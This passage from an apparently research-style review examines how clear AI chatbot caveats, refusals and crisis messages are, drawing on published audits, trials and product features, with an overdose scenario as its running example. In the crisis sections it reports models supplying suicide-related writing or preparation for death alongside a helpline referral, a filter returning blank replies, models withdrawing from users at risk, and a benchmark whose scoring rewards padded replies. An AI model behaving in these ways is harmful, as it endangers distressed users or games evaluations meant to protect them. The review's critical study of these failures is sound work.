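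Length is a more ordinary source of conflict. Reasons, apologies and reassurance add words, and a person under stress may have little working memory to spare. The antidepressant reply can include them because the user is in no immediate danger, but the reply to Rosa should leave them out, at least in the first message. "No. Don't take any more. Call 911 now" may sound abrupt, but it answers her question, doesn't blame her and tells her what to do.

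These recommendations rest more on reasoning than on evidence, because no published study appears to have tested what readers understand from an AI refusal. Zheng and colleagues measured perceived compliance, Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction and perceived accuracy, and Tang and colleagues asked about people's experiences. None asked participants what the chatbot had declined to do or what they should do next. Their participants were also mostly good readers of English. In Zheng and colleagues' study, 80 percent were native or bilingual speakers, and only one of 480 reported intermediate English. Nahar and colleagues recruited only fluent speakers. The studies therefore largely leave out the readers most likely to misunderstand a refusal, including the less educated users whom some models have refused more often.

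## Caveats, disclaimers and the length of replies

Chatbot answers often come with caveats. The reader then has to understand the answer and the caveats, and work out how the caveats change it. This effort is worthwhile if caveats lead to better decisions, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

### How a caveat adds load

Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is fine for a headache that has lasted two days. The chatbot says yes, explains the dose, and ends with this invented caveat:

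"You should seek immediate medical attention if your headache was sudden and severe, or if you also have confusion, weakness or a stiff neck. Most headaches are not serious, but only an examination can rule out a serious cause. If your symptoms last more than a few days, you may want to see a healthcare professional."

The caveat adds 67 words to the answer, and the instruction to get help immediately doesn't begin until the 54th word. By the time readers reach "unless", they have planned to wait a few days. They have to keep that plan in mind while they check four danger signs, then drop it if any applies.

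The hedged probabilities add to the reader's effort. "Most headaches are not serious" is reassuring and "cannot be ruled out" is worrying, but neither helps readers judge whether their own headache is serious. The reply also gives the reasons not to rely on ibuprofen separately from the advice to take it, so a reader who stops after the dose misses them.

A better version would go before the dose:

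"If the headache was sudden and very bad, call 911 now. Also call 911 if you feel confused or weak, or your neck is stiff. Otherwise, see a doctor if it still hurts on Friday. I can't examine you, so I can't rule out a serious cause."

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The sudden, severe headache comes first | People who stop reading early still see it |
| "Call 911 now" replaces "seek immediate medical attention" | The reader doesn't have to work out what to do |
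| Separate sentences replace "unless" | The reader can check one rule at a time |
| "On Friday" replaces "more than a few days" | The reader doesn't have to decide how many days "a few" means |
| "Most headaches are not serious" disappears | A worried reader might take it as the answer and stop there |
| "I can't examine you" replaces "not a substitute for professional medical advice" | The reader learns what the chatbot can't do and why it matters |

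The new version has 47 words, only 20 fewer than the original, and most of the benefit should come from the order. But without the reassurance, some people with ordinary headaches may worry more or call 911 unnecessarily. And a confused reader may not notice their own confusion, however clear the wording is.

### Signs of difficulty in 84,000 conversations

The largest study of difficulty in real chatbot conversations gives little support for simply making every reply shorter. Wang and colleagues analyzed about 43,100 conversations on finance and 41,500 on health, which US users of ChatGPT and Gemini agreed to share. The conversations date from July to October 2025, and fewer than 4 percent were with Gemini.

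The researchers looked for signs of confusion in what users typed, such as repeated questions. Software removed common words, compared each message with the user's earlier ones, and counted a repetition if the similarity score reached 0.72, where identical messages score 1. Someone who asked "Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets?" and later typed "ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets??" would count as repeating the question. The rule can also wrongly count new questions as repetitions. "Is ibuprofen safe with alcohol?" and "Is ibuprofen safe with aspirin?" score about 0.73 if the software removes only "is" and "with", because most of the remaining letters match.

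The other sign was a request for clarification, such as "I don't get your answer". A small language model, trained on messages that people had labeled, separated these requests from questions about the subject itself, such as what a term means.

Wang and colleagues then measured five features of the chatbot's replies, using only replies that came before the first sign of trouble. For the finance conversations, the basic results were:

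| Feature of the replies | How the researchers measured it | Link with repeated questions | Link with requests for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Flesch Reading Ease | None clear | Slightly more requests when text was easier |
| Length | Average words per reply | Fewer repeats when replies were longer | None clear |
| Formatting | Lists, headings, bold text and emojis per 30 words | More repeats with more formatting | None clear |
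| Variety of vocabulary | How long the text runs before repeated words build up | Fewer repeats with more variety | None clear |
| Information density | Nouns, verbs and adjectives divided by other words | None clear | None clear |

Most surprisingly, each extra word in a reply was associated with about 0.3 percent lower odds of a repeated question, or about a quarter lower for 100 extra words. The health conversations had the same pattern. Longer replies may answer more of what users want to know. In the health conversations, more formatting was associated with more repeated questions but fewer requests for clarification, so the two signs of difficulty didn't always agree.

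The links also depended on how features combined. In both subjects, a varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated questions when replies were short, but this link weakened as replies grew longer. In finance, it disappeared at around 600 words. Longer finance replies went with fewer requests for clarification when the text was hard to read or low in information density, and with more requests when it was easy to read or dense. These last two patterns did not appear clearly in the health conversations.

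Wang and colleagues suggest thinking of a reply as having a "complexity budget". A reader may cope with one demanding feature, such as length, if the reply is otherwise simple. This is an interpretation of the results, because nobody measured how much the users could handle. Still, it fits caveats quite well. One condition added to a two-sentence answer may be easy to take in, while the same condition at the end of a long, dense answer may be too much.

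Conversations about mental and behavioral conditions had 1.86 times the odds of a request for clarification, and those about injuries and poisoning had 1.52 times the odds, compared with health conversations that mentioned no disease. Safety messages are especially likely in both kinds of conversation.

### What the conversations can't establish

Because nobody randomly assigned users to shorter or longer replies, the study can't show that length caused or prevented confusion. People who ask for long explanations may differ from people who want a quick fact. A chatbot may also write more simply for someone who already seems confused, which would make easy text look like a cause of confusion.

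For conversations with a repeated question, the researchers averaged the length of only the replies before it, but for the rest they averaged all the replies. If replies tend to get longer or shorter as a conversation goes on, this difference alone could create a link between reply length and repeated questions. The listed controls also don't include the number of messages, and a user who sends twenty messages has many more chances to repeat a question than a user who sends two.

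The biggest limitation for safety messages is that some misunderstandings don't show up in the conversation. If Rosa took "many possible causes, a number of which are not serious" to mean she could go to bed, she wouldn't type anything else, and the conversation would look like a success.

Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked an AI model's explanations for mistakes. When the model's reasoning was wrong, people spotted the errors more accurately in medium-length explanations than in shorter or longer ones. This result supports neither making every reply as short as possible nor adding every qualification.

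### How often chatbots add caveats

Published figures on medical caveats range from about 1 percent of replies to 97 percent, mainly because researchers count different things.

The lowest figure for disclaimers in medical replies comes from Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each of 500 common medical questions three times. They counted as disclaimers only statements about the model's own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 12.4 percent for 2023 models, 7.5 percent for 2024 models and 0.97 percent for 2025 models.

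They did not count advice to see a doctor. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) found such advice in 97 percent of the 908 replies that four models gave to real patients' questions in July 2025. Models could therefore have stopped saying "I'm not a doctor" while still saying "see a doctor". Losing the disclaimer matters less to most readers, because only the advice tells them what to do.

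A larger audit from November, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), measured both phrases in 35,055 replies about mental health from 41 models. Its prompts described the same cases as if a clinician, a relative or the patient were writing.

| Study | Statement counted | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | The model is not a medical professional | 0.97% |
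| Flathers and colleagues | The model is not a doctor or not qualified | 11% |
| Flathers and colleagues | See a professional | 85% |
| Reis and colleagues | See a professional | 97% |

The 85 percent figure, which came from a model judge, may be somewhat too high. On a sample that people also checked, the judge flagged 85 percent of replies and the people flagged 74 percent.

The audit found no clear trend from older to newer models, unlike the steady decline that Sharma and colleagues reported. Twenty-one of the 41 models called themselves unqualified in fewer than 2 percent of replies, but Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91 percent. The questions clearly matter as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model in Sharma and colleagues' study, gave a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of its mental health replies there, but in the audit the figure was 12 percent when a patient was asking.

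Other studies also suggest that a single overall disclaimer rate means little. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of replies to questions about back pain, reports disclaimers in 82.8 percent of replies to text questions but only 28 percent of replies involving images. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o's disclaimers on mammograms had fallen to zero by its November 2024 version. Yet in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9 percent of its replies about children's hip X-rays.

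### Caveats for patients and caveats for doctors

In Flathers and colleagues' audit, the models advised seeing a professional in 95 percent of replies to patients and relatives and 66 percent of replies to clinicians. Some of this difference makes sense, since clinicians are already professionals. But patients also got less information. When asked an open question about what to do, the models recommended the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder in 92 percent of replies to clinicians and 18 percent of replies to patients. When asked directly about medicines, they recommended it to patients 79 percent of the time. A patient who had never heard of the drug might not know to ask about medicines.

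Reis and colleagues examined whether the advice changed with urgency. A doctor and a psychologist had rated 77 of the 227 questions as suitable for self-care or a delayed visit, 110 as needing a routine appointment and 40 as needing prompt attention. All four models gave stronger advice in more urgent cases, but GPT-4o told people to get help urgently in only 23 replies, two of them to low-urgency questions. It therefore answered at least 19 of the 40 most urgent questions without telling the person to get help urgently. The exact number is uncertain because GPT-4o also scored the replies, and its scores agreed only moderately with doctors' scores.

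The models were more cautious about minor problems. Only 30 of the 908 replies had no advice to see a professional, so at least 278 of the 308 replies to low-urgency questions had it. Some of this advice was conditional, as in "If your pain persists or gets worse, you should see a doctor." Human raters often chose the "conditional" category, while model judges chose it less, so even careful readers can disagree about whether the advice is to go now or wait.

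Reply length had almost no relation to how firmly a model referred people to a doctor. Claude Sonnet 4's replies averaged 215 words and Grok 3's averaged 785, but Claude gave 87 urgent referrals and Grok gave 52.

### Do disclaimers change decisions?

The best evidence for disclaimers comes from a small experiment with voice assistants. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people read medical questions aloud to four simulated assistants, whose advice would have been harmful to follow. After some answers, the assistant warned them not to act before talking to a doctor. People who heard the warning were much more likely to say they would contact a health professional before acting.

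This is encouraging, but the participants weren't ill and only said what they would do. Thirty of the 32 had adequate health literacy, so the experiment can't show whether a weak reader would benefit. The warning included an action to take, unlike "I am an AI", and was spoken immediately after the advice, so nobody had to find it at the bottom of a screen.

In the same experiment, people were more likely to follow the harmful advice when the assistant had first repeated their question correctly. Being understood seems to have made the advice more convincing. A chatbot that carefully restates a user's symptoms could have the same effect.

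Later studies are less favorable. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain, rashes and fever in a child. The effect of disclaimers on willingness to seek a second opinion varied by scenario. The study can't show why, because the replies also differed in accuracy and tone, everyone saw them in the same order, and the AI-written disclaimers varied in strength.

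Its results on accuracy are a better argument for some kind of warning. Participants usually recognized bad advice, but 36 percent accepted an inaccurate reply about a headache with disturbed vision and 27 percent accepted one about chest pain, compared with 11 percent for heartburn. People may be least able to judge a chatbot's answer when a mistake would be most dangerous, but five inaccurate replies are too few to be sure, and the researchers decided which replies were inaccurate without asking a clinician.

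*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a randomized experiment with 400 people, tested a reminder closer to the standard ones on chatbots. Participants got advice from an AI model on logic puzzles and on estimating numbers from pictures. Some also saw a line telling them to verify the advice because "I may not have complete information about your context". According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review that summarizes the results, this disclaimer and two other interventions each made people less likely to accept wrong advice in at least some conditions. But they generally didn't make people better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, which is what a warning should achieve.

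General wariness could do harm in an emergency. If a chatbot tells Rosa to call 911 and then adds that its information may be inaccurate, she may doubt the instruction she most needs to follow.

*Always Check Important Information!* describes three experiments on disclaimers in AI-written science texts. Reis and colleagues cite it as evidence that disclaimers alone may have little effect on what people think and do. They conclude from this paper and Bickmore and colleagues' experiment that the effect depends on context, and suspect that the type of disclaimer matters too.

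### How people read "I'm not sure"

A model can also express doubt within the answer, which can lower people's confidence in it. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people were least confident in an AI model's answer when its explanation included "I am not sure", more confident when it included "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the model sounded certain. The length of the explanation also affected their confidence, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

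Denecke and Gabarron found that tone had much less effect. Their participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, whether its wording was confident or tentative. This may be because "I am not sure" states the doubt directly, while a tentative medical reply may only use words such as "might" and "could", which people expect in medical replies. If so, a chatbot that really doesn't know should say so in a separate sentence.

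Expressing doubt can also make readers less sure of their own judgment. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants answered questions with help from an AI model, and some of them saw how uncertain the model was. Two of the three ways of showing this uncertainty lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 to 4.09 or 3.96 on a five-point scale. The drop was about the same whether the model was right or wrong. Some loss of confidence may be healthy when people are solving puzzles, but it could delay a frightened person deciding whether to call an ambulance.

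In a long reply, readers also have to find the doubtful part before they can act on it. *U-Lens* (2026) describes this as a continuing process of locating uncertainty, judging it and responding to it. For a safety message, the simplest solution is to attach the doubt to the fact it concerns. "I don't know how many tablets you took, so call 911 now" gives the uncertainty as a reason to act, while "This information may be incomplete" leaves the reader to decide what to do.

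### Repeated warnings

As the first section noted, people may learn to skip caveats that they see all the time, and 95 percent of the replies in Flathers and colleagues' audit advised consulting a professional. However, direct evidence that chatbot users learn to skip such advice is weak.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, while others had one in a banner at the top or in small or bold type at the end. The disclaimer's position made no statistically significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them.

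Todkar interprets low ratings for banners on the AI texts as a sign that people ignore familiar warnings. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, hardly less than the 3.23 to 3.40 from people who saw one, so the question was a poor measure. The study also didn't compare people's reactions to early and later warnings, which a test of habituation requires. Its most useful finding is that some participants said in written comments that they took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more because of it.

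*To Rely or Not to Rely?* acknowledges that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect over time. According to research cited by Bickmore and colleagues, people also become annoyed by spoken warnings and ignore them if they hear them too often, especially when the warnings are false alarms. A company could test this by tracking whether regular users act on caveats less often than new users.

### The Oxford-led trial

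A model's medical knowledge doesn't guarantee that the people who use it will make good decisions. Heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* describes a randomized trial in which University of Oxford researchers gave each of 1,298 people in Great Britain a medical scenario, such as a sudden severe headache or chest pain during pregnancy. The central finding was that the models' clinical knowledge did not carry over into conversations with ordinary people.

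This evidence is important because most research on caveats scores the reply and doesn't study how readers respond to it. But the overall result can't show how many people missed or misread urgent advice. A conversation can also fail because the user leaves out a symptom, the model asks the wrong question, or the user understands the advice and rejects it. A clearer caveat would help with only some of these problems. The participants also worked from a written scenario rather than their own symptoms.

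### Which caveats to keep

The case for fewer caveats is strongest for general statements such as "This is not medical advice". They take up space and give users nothing to act on, and the evidence that they improve decisions is poor. They also may not indicate which answers are risky. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, a test with ten invented eye problems, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no relation to how often its answers were potentially harmful. Reis and colleagues warn that routine advice to see a doctor could lead people to overuse health services, and users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed found such advice patronizing.

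The case for keeping caveats is that chatbots still make mistakes and people don't always notice them. Bickmore and colleagues' experiment suggests that a clear warning can make people check before they act. Sharma and colleagues found that models included disclaimers more often in replies about images of serious conditions than in replies about images of harmless ones. They want a disclaimer in every medical reply, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Reis and colleagues regard a general disclaimer or referral as the minimum standard.

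Adapting caveats to the case is easier to defend than putting one in every reply, because a warning that appears everywhere can't help people tell a dangerous headache from an ordinary one. But simply telling a model to use fewer caveats could also remove important ones, such as "Don't take ibuprofen if you take blood thinners". As with emergency instructions, an editor can cut whatever readers don't need in order to act correctly, which would usually include "I am an AI". The warning about blood thinners should stay, and it belongs before the dose so that people who take them see it in time.

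## Crisis messages and getting to human help

A crisis message succeeds only if the user reaches someone who can help. The system has to detect the danger, choose a reply and display it, and then the user has to make contact. Researchers have tested detection and replies on thousands of messages, but few studies track whether users then call for help.

### Detecting the danger

A chatbot company can identify a user at risk in two ways. The model may detect the risk as it writes its reply, and a separate program may also check the conversation. According to Anthropic, the program on Claude's website is a classifier, a small AI model that looks for signs of suicidal thinking and for fiction about suicide. When it finds either, a banner appears with ways to reach human help.

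The banner and the reply come from separate systems, so they may not match. Rosa could see a reply with instructions to call 911 about the tablets and a banner with the number 988. Both would be reasonable, but she would have to work out which number to call first.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues) tested five models on 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. Several models were generally reliable when a user disclosed a crisis openly, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic replies. Rosa's "cant do this anymore" is this kind of ambiguous sign.

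A banner can also disappear when the user adds harmless details. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, is supposed to direct people at high risk to 988. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that the service's alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases but failed to appear when users described specific plans. In one test, which the lead researcher described to Medical Brief, a 27-year-old patient said he had been thinking about taking a lot of pills, and the banner appeared every time. When the researchers added normal lab results to the same words, it appeared in none of 16 attempts. Users can't know which details will affect a banner, so the reply should also include the number.

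The opposite problem is showing crisis messages to people who don't need them. Anthropic's help article *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the company would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. This is sensible given the stakes, but people stop noticing messages they see often. Claude's banner doesn't appear again for about two hours, which limits the repetition, but someone who dismisses it at midnight and feels suicidal at one o'clock won't see it then.

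### How often replies offer help

*DistressBench*, the Scale AI test described in the first section, includes a closer review of 200 of the conversations in which a model had missed a step. In 94.5 percent of them, the model had offered some route to human help, and in 77 percent it had named a crisis line or emergency service. The test's 35.3 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that models recognized crises and then offered no help.

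Models offered no route to human help in only 5.5 percent of the 200 conversations. If every reply that met all the clinicians' referral criteria offered such a route, models failed to offer one in about 2 percent of the crises they recognized. That figure excludes the roughly one-third of all conversations in which a model missed at least one criterion for recognizing the crisis.

In 18% of the 200 conversations, the last reply gave no route to help, sometimes because the model had given one earlier and didn't repeat it, though "Call or text 988" is only four words. A calm user could scroll back to find the number, but someone in distress may look only at the latest message.

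Models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving useful help. The median model met 94.5 percent of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, 70.3 percent of those for practical resources, and 46 percent of those for de-escalation (helping to calm an immediate crisis). Replies were hardly better when the simulated user had begun to act on a plan than when they were still making one.

One model returned nothing in 7.5 percent of conversations. The blank replies mostly affected users who were becoming agitated, and hardly ever those who were planning suicide. The researchers interpret this as a safety filter responding to the wrong signal. An empty reply can't contain anything dangerous, but it gives the user no number to call and may make them think the app has broken.

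The scoring also favors long replies, which is a problem when judging messages to people in distress. The highest-scoring model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 percent of the criteria, weighted by importance. Its median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the models as a group. An average adult would need about three minutes to read that. Adjusting for length moved the model from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or setting out a safety plan takes extra words. Even so, a model could raise its score by adding useful steps until the reply is too long for a frightened reader to finish.

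The clinicians disagreed about what counts as recognizing a crisis. Some wanted the reply to name the distress, while others accepted a reply that only implied it. Naming it is safer for readers who miss hints. "It sounds like you might be thinking about suicide" shows the user what the chatbot has understood and gives them a chance to correct it.

### When a model withdraws

A reply can include a helpline number and still seem like a dismissal. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in 2025. Each client revealed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The participants checked each of the 829 replies for five things, including whether it named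 the danger, gave a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking.

As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite further conversation, and it often failed to acknowledge the risk explicitly. Judd and colleagues warn that users could take this as dismissal or abandonment, which is close to what people described in the interviews about refusals. The study covered only one model, and clinicians, rather than people at risk, judged its replies. It is evidence of a possible problem but can't show how common that problem is in current chatbots.

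Continuing the conversation also carries a risk, because a user who feels better after chatting may not contact anyone else. But a reply can direct the user to human help without ending the conversation, for example with "Call or text 988 now. You can keep writing to me while you wait."

Some replies contain both a referral and harmful help. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still struggle with less clear-cut requests, such as creative writing about suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that a model may urge the user to seek support while also supplying the suicide-related writing or practical preparation for death that the user asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply such material with no safety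 message. But a user who asks for a farewell note and gets one with a helpline number under it still receives two conflicting messages.

### Labels and instructions

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reply more safely when they are told that a message is suicidal. The study used eight models and three sets of social media posts: 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a collection used to detect self-harm, and 243 from X. Each model replied to every post four times: once with the post alone, once with a label added, once with instructions from clinicians added, and once with both.

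The Reddit posts had labels for themes that software had detected, such as loneliness, self-hate or lethal suicidality. Posts in the other two sets were labeled as self-harm. A model judge checked each reply for 29 faults, including ignoring the disclosure, giving inaccurate information and claiming too much certainty. The researchers counted a reply as risky if it had at least one fault.

On the Reddit posts, labels made the replies of four models significantly riskier and did not make any model's replies significantly safer:

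| Model | Risky replies, post alone | Risky replies, post with label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 64.4% |

The labels did make some models more willing to engage. Llama's refusals fell from 12.9 to 1.2 percent, but the share of risky replies rose, so many of the extra replies must have had faults. On the posts from X, a label made Gemma less likely to ignore the disclosure but raised its rate of inaccurate information from 13.6 to 63.2 percent. The errors included advice to escalate when it wasn't appropriate and irrelevant or unreliable support services, and a user in crisis who calls a service that can't help may not try another.

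The clinicians' instructions worked much better. The instructions divided messages into three levels of concern and set out how the model should respond to each. At the highest level, the model should put immediate safety first and point the user to crisis resources and trusted people. At the lowest, it should respond with empathy and avoid unnecessary talk of emergencies. The instructions alone significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons and reduced refusals among the models that refused most. With both the label and the instructions, 1.9 to 3.3 percent of replies to the Reddit posts were risky.

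The size of this improvement may partly reflect how the researchers scored the replies. The same team helped write the instructions and adapted the list of faults, so the instructions may have described much of what the judge checked. Most of the models were also small. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a person would find a reply supportive or be more likely to seek help. The comparison between labels and instructions is still useful because the same judge scored both.

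*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) simulated matching conversations with distressed users, some of whom also held a delusional belief, such as that self-harm had a spiritual purpose. Models noticed distress about equally often in both groups but were much less likely to direct the delusional users to support. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost entirely avoided this failure, while three smaller open models had severe problems. Asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying didn't fix the problem, but asking it to assess the delusion and work out how to respond narrowed the gap without closing it.

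A company's crisis detection is probably useful only if its model also has clear instructions about what to write. These could include putting the phone number first and using short sentences. The clinicians' protocol covers the structure of the reply, but the study did not measure readability.

### Supportive refusals

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, tried to make refusals more helpful in five areas, including suicide, drug use and violence. They drew on methods that counselors and crisis workers use, and gave each refusal four parts: a kind but clear refusal, a short self-help step, a referral and a hopeful closing. For Rosa, an invented reply in this form might read:

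"I can hear how much pain you're in, and I can't help you take more tablets. Breathing out slowly for a count of six may help. You can call or text 988 to talk to someone, so you don't have to get through tonight alone."

The researchers gave one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, either a minimal instruction or a long prompt describing this approach. On 500 test requests, the long prompt raised the model's score from 71.85 to 92.03 out of 100, a relative improvement of 28.1 percent. Training the model on examples made it refuse and give referrals almost every time, but its replies became less relevant to what the user had written.

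A model judge produced these scores by checking whether each reply refused, used a psychological technique, mentioned outside help and was relevant. A doctoral student in psychology and a business informatics student had rated 50 replies to help choose the judge. None of the four criteria measures whether a reader understood the message or knew what to do next. Three of them match instructions in the model's prompt, so higher scores were likely.

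The invented reply to Rosa could score well, but it would be a poor message for her. The referral starts only after 25 words, and 988 is the wrong number to call first about a possible overdose. The breathing exercise may suit someone who is panicking, but Rosa needs an ambulance. The prompt also requires the model to provide resources for every risk it finds, so someone who mentions drugs, violence and suicide could get several numbers at once. However, the model must put suicide first and match the user's style of language, which might help weak readers.

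### What the panels offer

Referrals have become more specific since the early chatbots. In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell, Babb and colleagues asked chatbots about a suicidal friend in 2023 and again in 2024. In 2023, only one of the three chatbots tested gave the number 988. The 2024 replies emphasized it much more.

The main companies now also show referrals in panels or banners. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes Google's redesigned panel for Gemini, which lets users contact a crisis line with one touch. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the helplines in ChatGPT and an optional way to alert a friend or relative.

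| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to reach a helpline | Local helplines; a "Help is available" message with 988 in the US | Call, text, chat or open the helpline's website | Call, text or chat, with services chosen by location |
| How long the offer stays | OpenAI gives no time | For the rest of the conversation | Until the user dismisses it; it then stays away for about two hours |
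| Other help | Alerts to a trusted contact | None described | An online safety plan |

One-touch contact is probably the most useful feature for a stressed user because it saves them from remembering a number, switching apps and typing it in. Common Sense Media (2026) also found in its test of Claude that people could call or text 988 directly from the chat. Keeping the option visible, as Gemini does, helps someone who isn't ready to call when it first appears.

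Choosing between several ways to make contact takes effort. Offering them still seems worthwhile, because someone who can't speak safely at home may be able to text. A panel could reduce the effort by making one option prominent and the others smaller.

The instructions for using a service can also be confusing. Anthropic's published crisis protocol lists Crisis Text Line with the instruction "Text HOME to 741741". Someone who has never used a text code might not realize that HOME is the word to send, and could read the instruction as advice to text their family. "Send the word HOME to 741741" would be clearer, and a button that opened a ready-written message would be clearer still.

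If a system chooses a helpline by location, a visitor or recent immigrant in the United States may get the right number with an explanation they can't understand. Claude's safety plan tool is available in nine languages, and, according to the help article, many helplines offer support in local languages. But users have to understand the first screen to find these options.

The help article recommends making the safety plan when feeling steadier, and tells people in crisis to contact a helpline instead. The nonprofit Koko provides the plan, which takes about five minutes and guides people one step at a time through their warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. This should be easier to follow than a long page of advice.

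Google worked with clinical experts on its panel, and Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines. None of the descriptions from Google, Anthropic, or OpenAI mentions a reading level or a comprehension test.

### Whether people make contact

A user may understand a crisis message but decide not to act on it. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied this problem in a randomized trial, published in 2019, with Koko, which then ran a peer support app. Software identified users who seemed to be in crisis, and the app referred them to crisis services. Some of these users also received a short automated exchange designed to address their reasons for not using the referral.

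Only about 22 percent of the users in crisis said they were very likely to use the referral. The most common reasons against using it were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. Among people who answered a follow-up several hours later, those who had received the extra exchange were 23 percent more likely to report having used a crisis service. Fewer than half of the participants answered, and the result relies on self-reports. Even so, reported use of a crisis service is much closer to the outcome that matters than a model judge's score.

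The reasons people gave are especially relevant to chatbots. A user who just wants to chat can already do that with the chatbot, so a helpline has to offer more than conversation. A message could explain the difference: "A trained person will answer. They can help you stay safe tonight." This is slightly longer than a phone number alone, but it addresses a likely objection. In an overdose, this explanation should come after the instruction to call 911.

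Some people also don't know what will happen when they call. The number 988 has existed only since 2022, so a user may not recognize it. Others worry about the cost, about who will find out, or about the police coming to the door. The help article on Claude explains that helplines are free, although normal phone charges may apply, and that callers can stay anonymous. It also suggests something to say, such as "I'm not sure where to start."

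The article is less clear about who might come. It says helplines generally won't contact family or anyone else unless there is an immediate, serious safety risk, but it doesn't mention police or an ambulance. A panel could say, "It's free. What you say usually stays private, unless they think your life is in danger." The exception might put some people off, but leaving it out would be misleading and could destroy their trust if help arrived without warning. No published trial appears to have tested this wording in a chatbot.

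Someone in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to open a long help article to find answers, so the most important ones, about cost and privacy, could go next to the call button.

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature instead lets the company alert someone the user knows. The user names an adult in advance, and that person must accept within a week. If automated systems later detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short notice without details of the chat.

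Notifying a contact could help people who would never call a stranger. It might also help someone who can't explain the problem, since the contact is asked to check in first. But OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour, which is too slow for an overdose. The message that someone may be notified could also frighten a user who has second thoughts about sharing, so it would need to say clearly what the contact will and won't see.

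The feature also works only if the user has already set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) notes that the setup may be challenging for someone in crisis. A person who first needs it at one in the morning would have to find the setting, choose someone and wait for them to accept. A direct suggestion such as "Is there someone who could come over now?" would be more practical then.

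### What the law requires

Two US state laws require a crisis protocol, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a guide published by an app company. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both apply to companion chatbots, which are broadly systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. How far the laws cover general-purpose chatbots depends on how each one defines a companion chatbot.

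New York requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service when they detect either. California requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a service such as a hotline or text line. Companies must also publish details of the protocol on their websites.

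Neither law sets a reading level for the crisis message or requires companies to test it with readers. California requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot isn't human when a user might otherwise be misled, but it doesn't apply that phrase to the crisis referral. The chatbot's first reply to Rosa would probably count as a referral under both laws because it names 988. Neither law addresses the 32-word sentence before the number or the possibility that she won't read that far.

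One argument for leaving the wording open is that a fixed text could become outdated, and the right message for someone planning suicide differs from the right one for Rosa. A law could avoid both problems by requiring companies to test their messages with the people likely to receive them, without prescribing the words. California will instead require annual reports, starting in July 2027, that include how many crisis referrals a company issued. A company could report that number without knowing whether anyone understood the referrals or called.

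## How to test whether safety messages are understood

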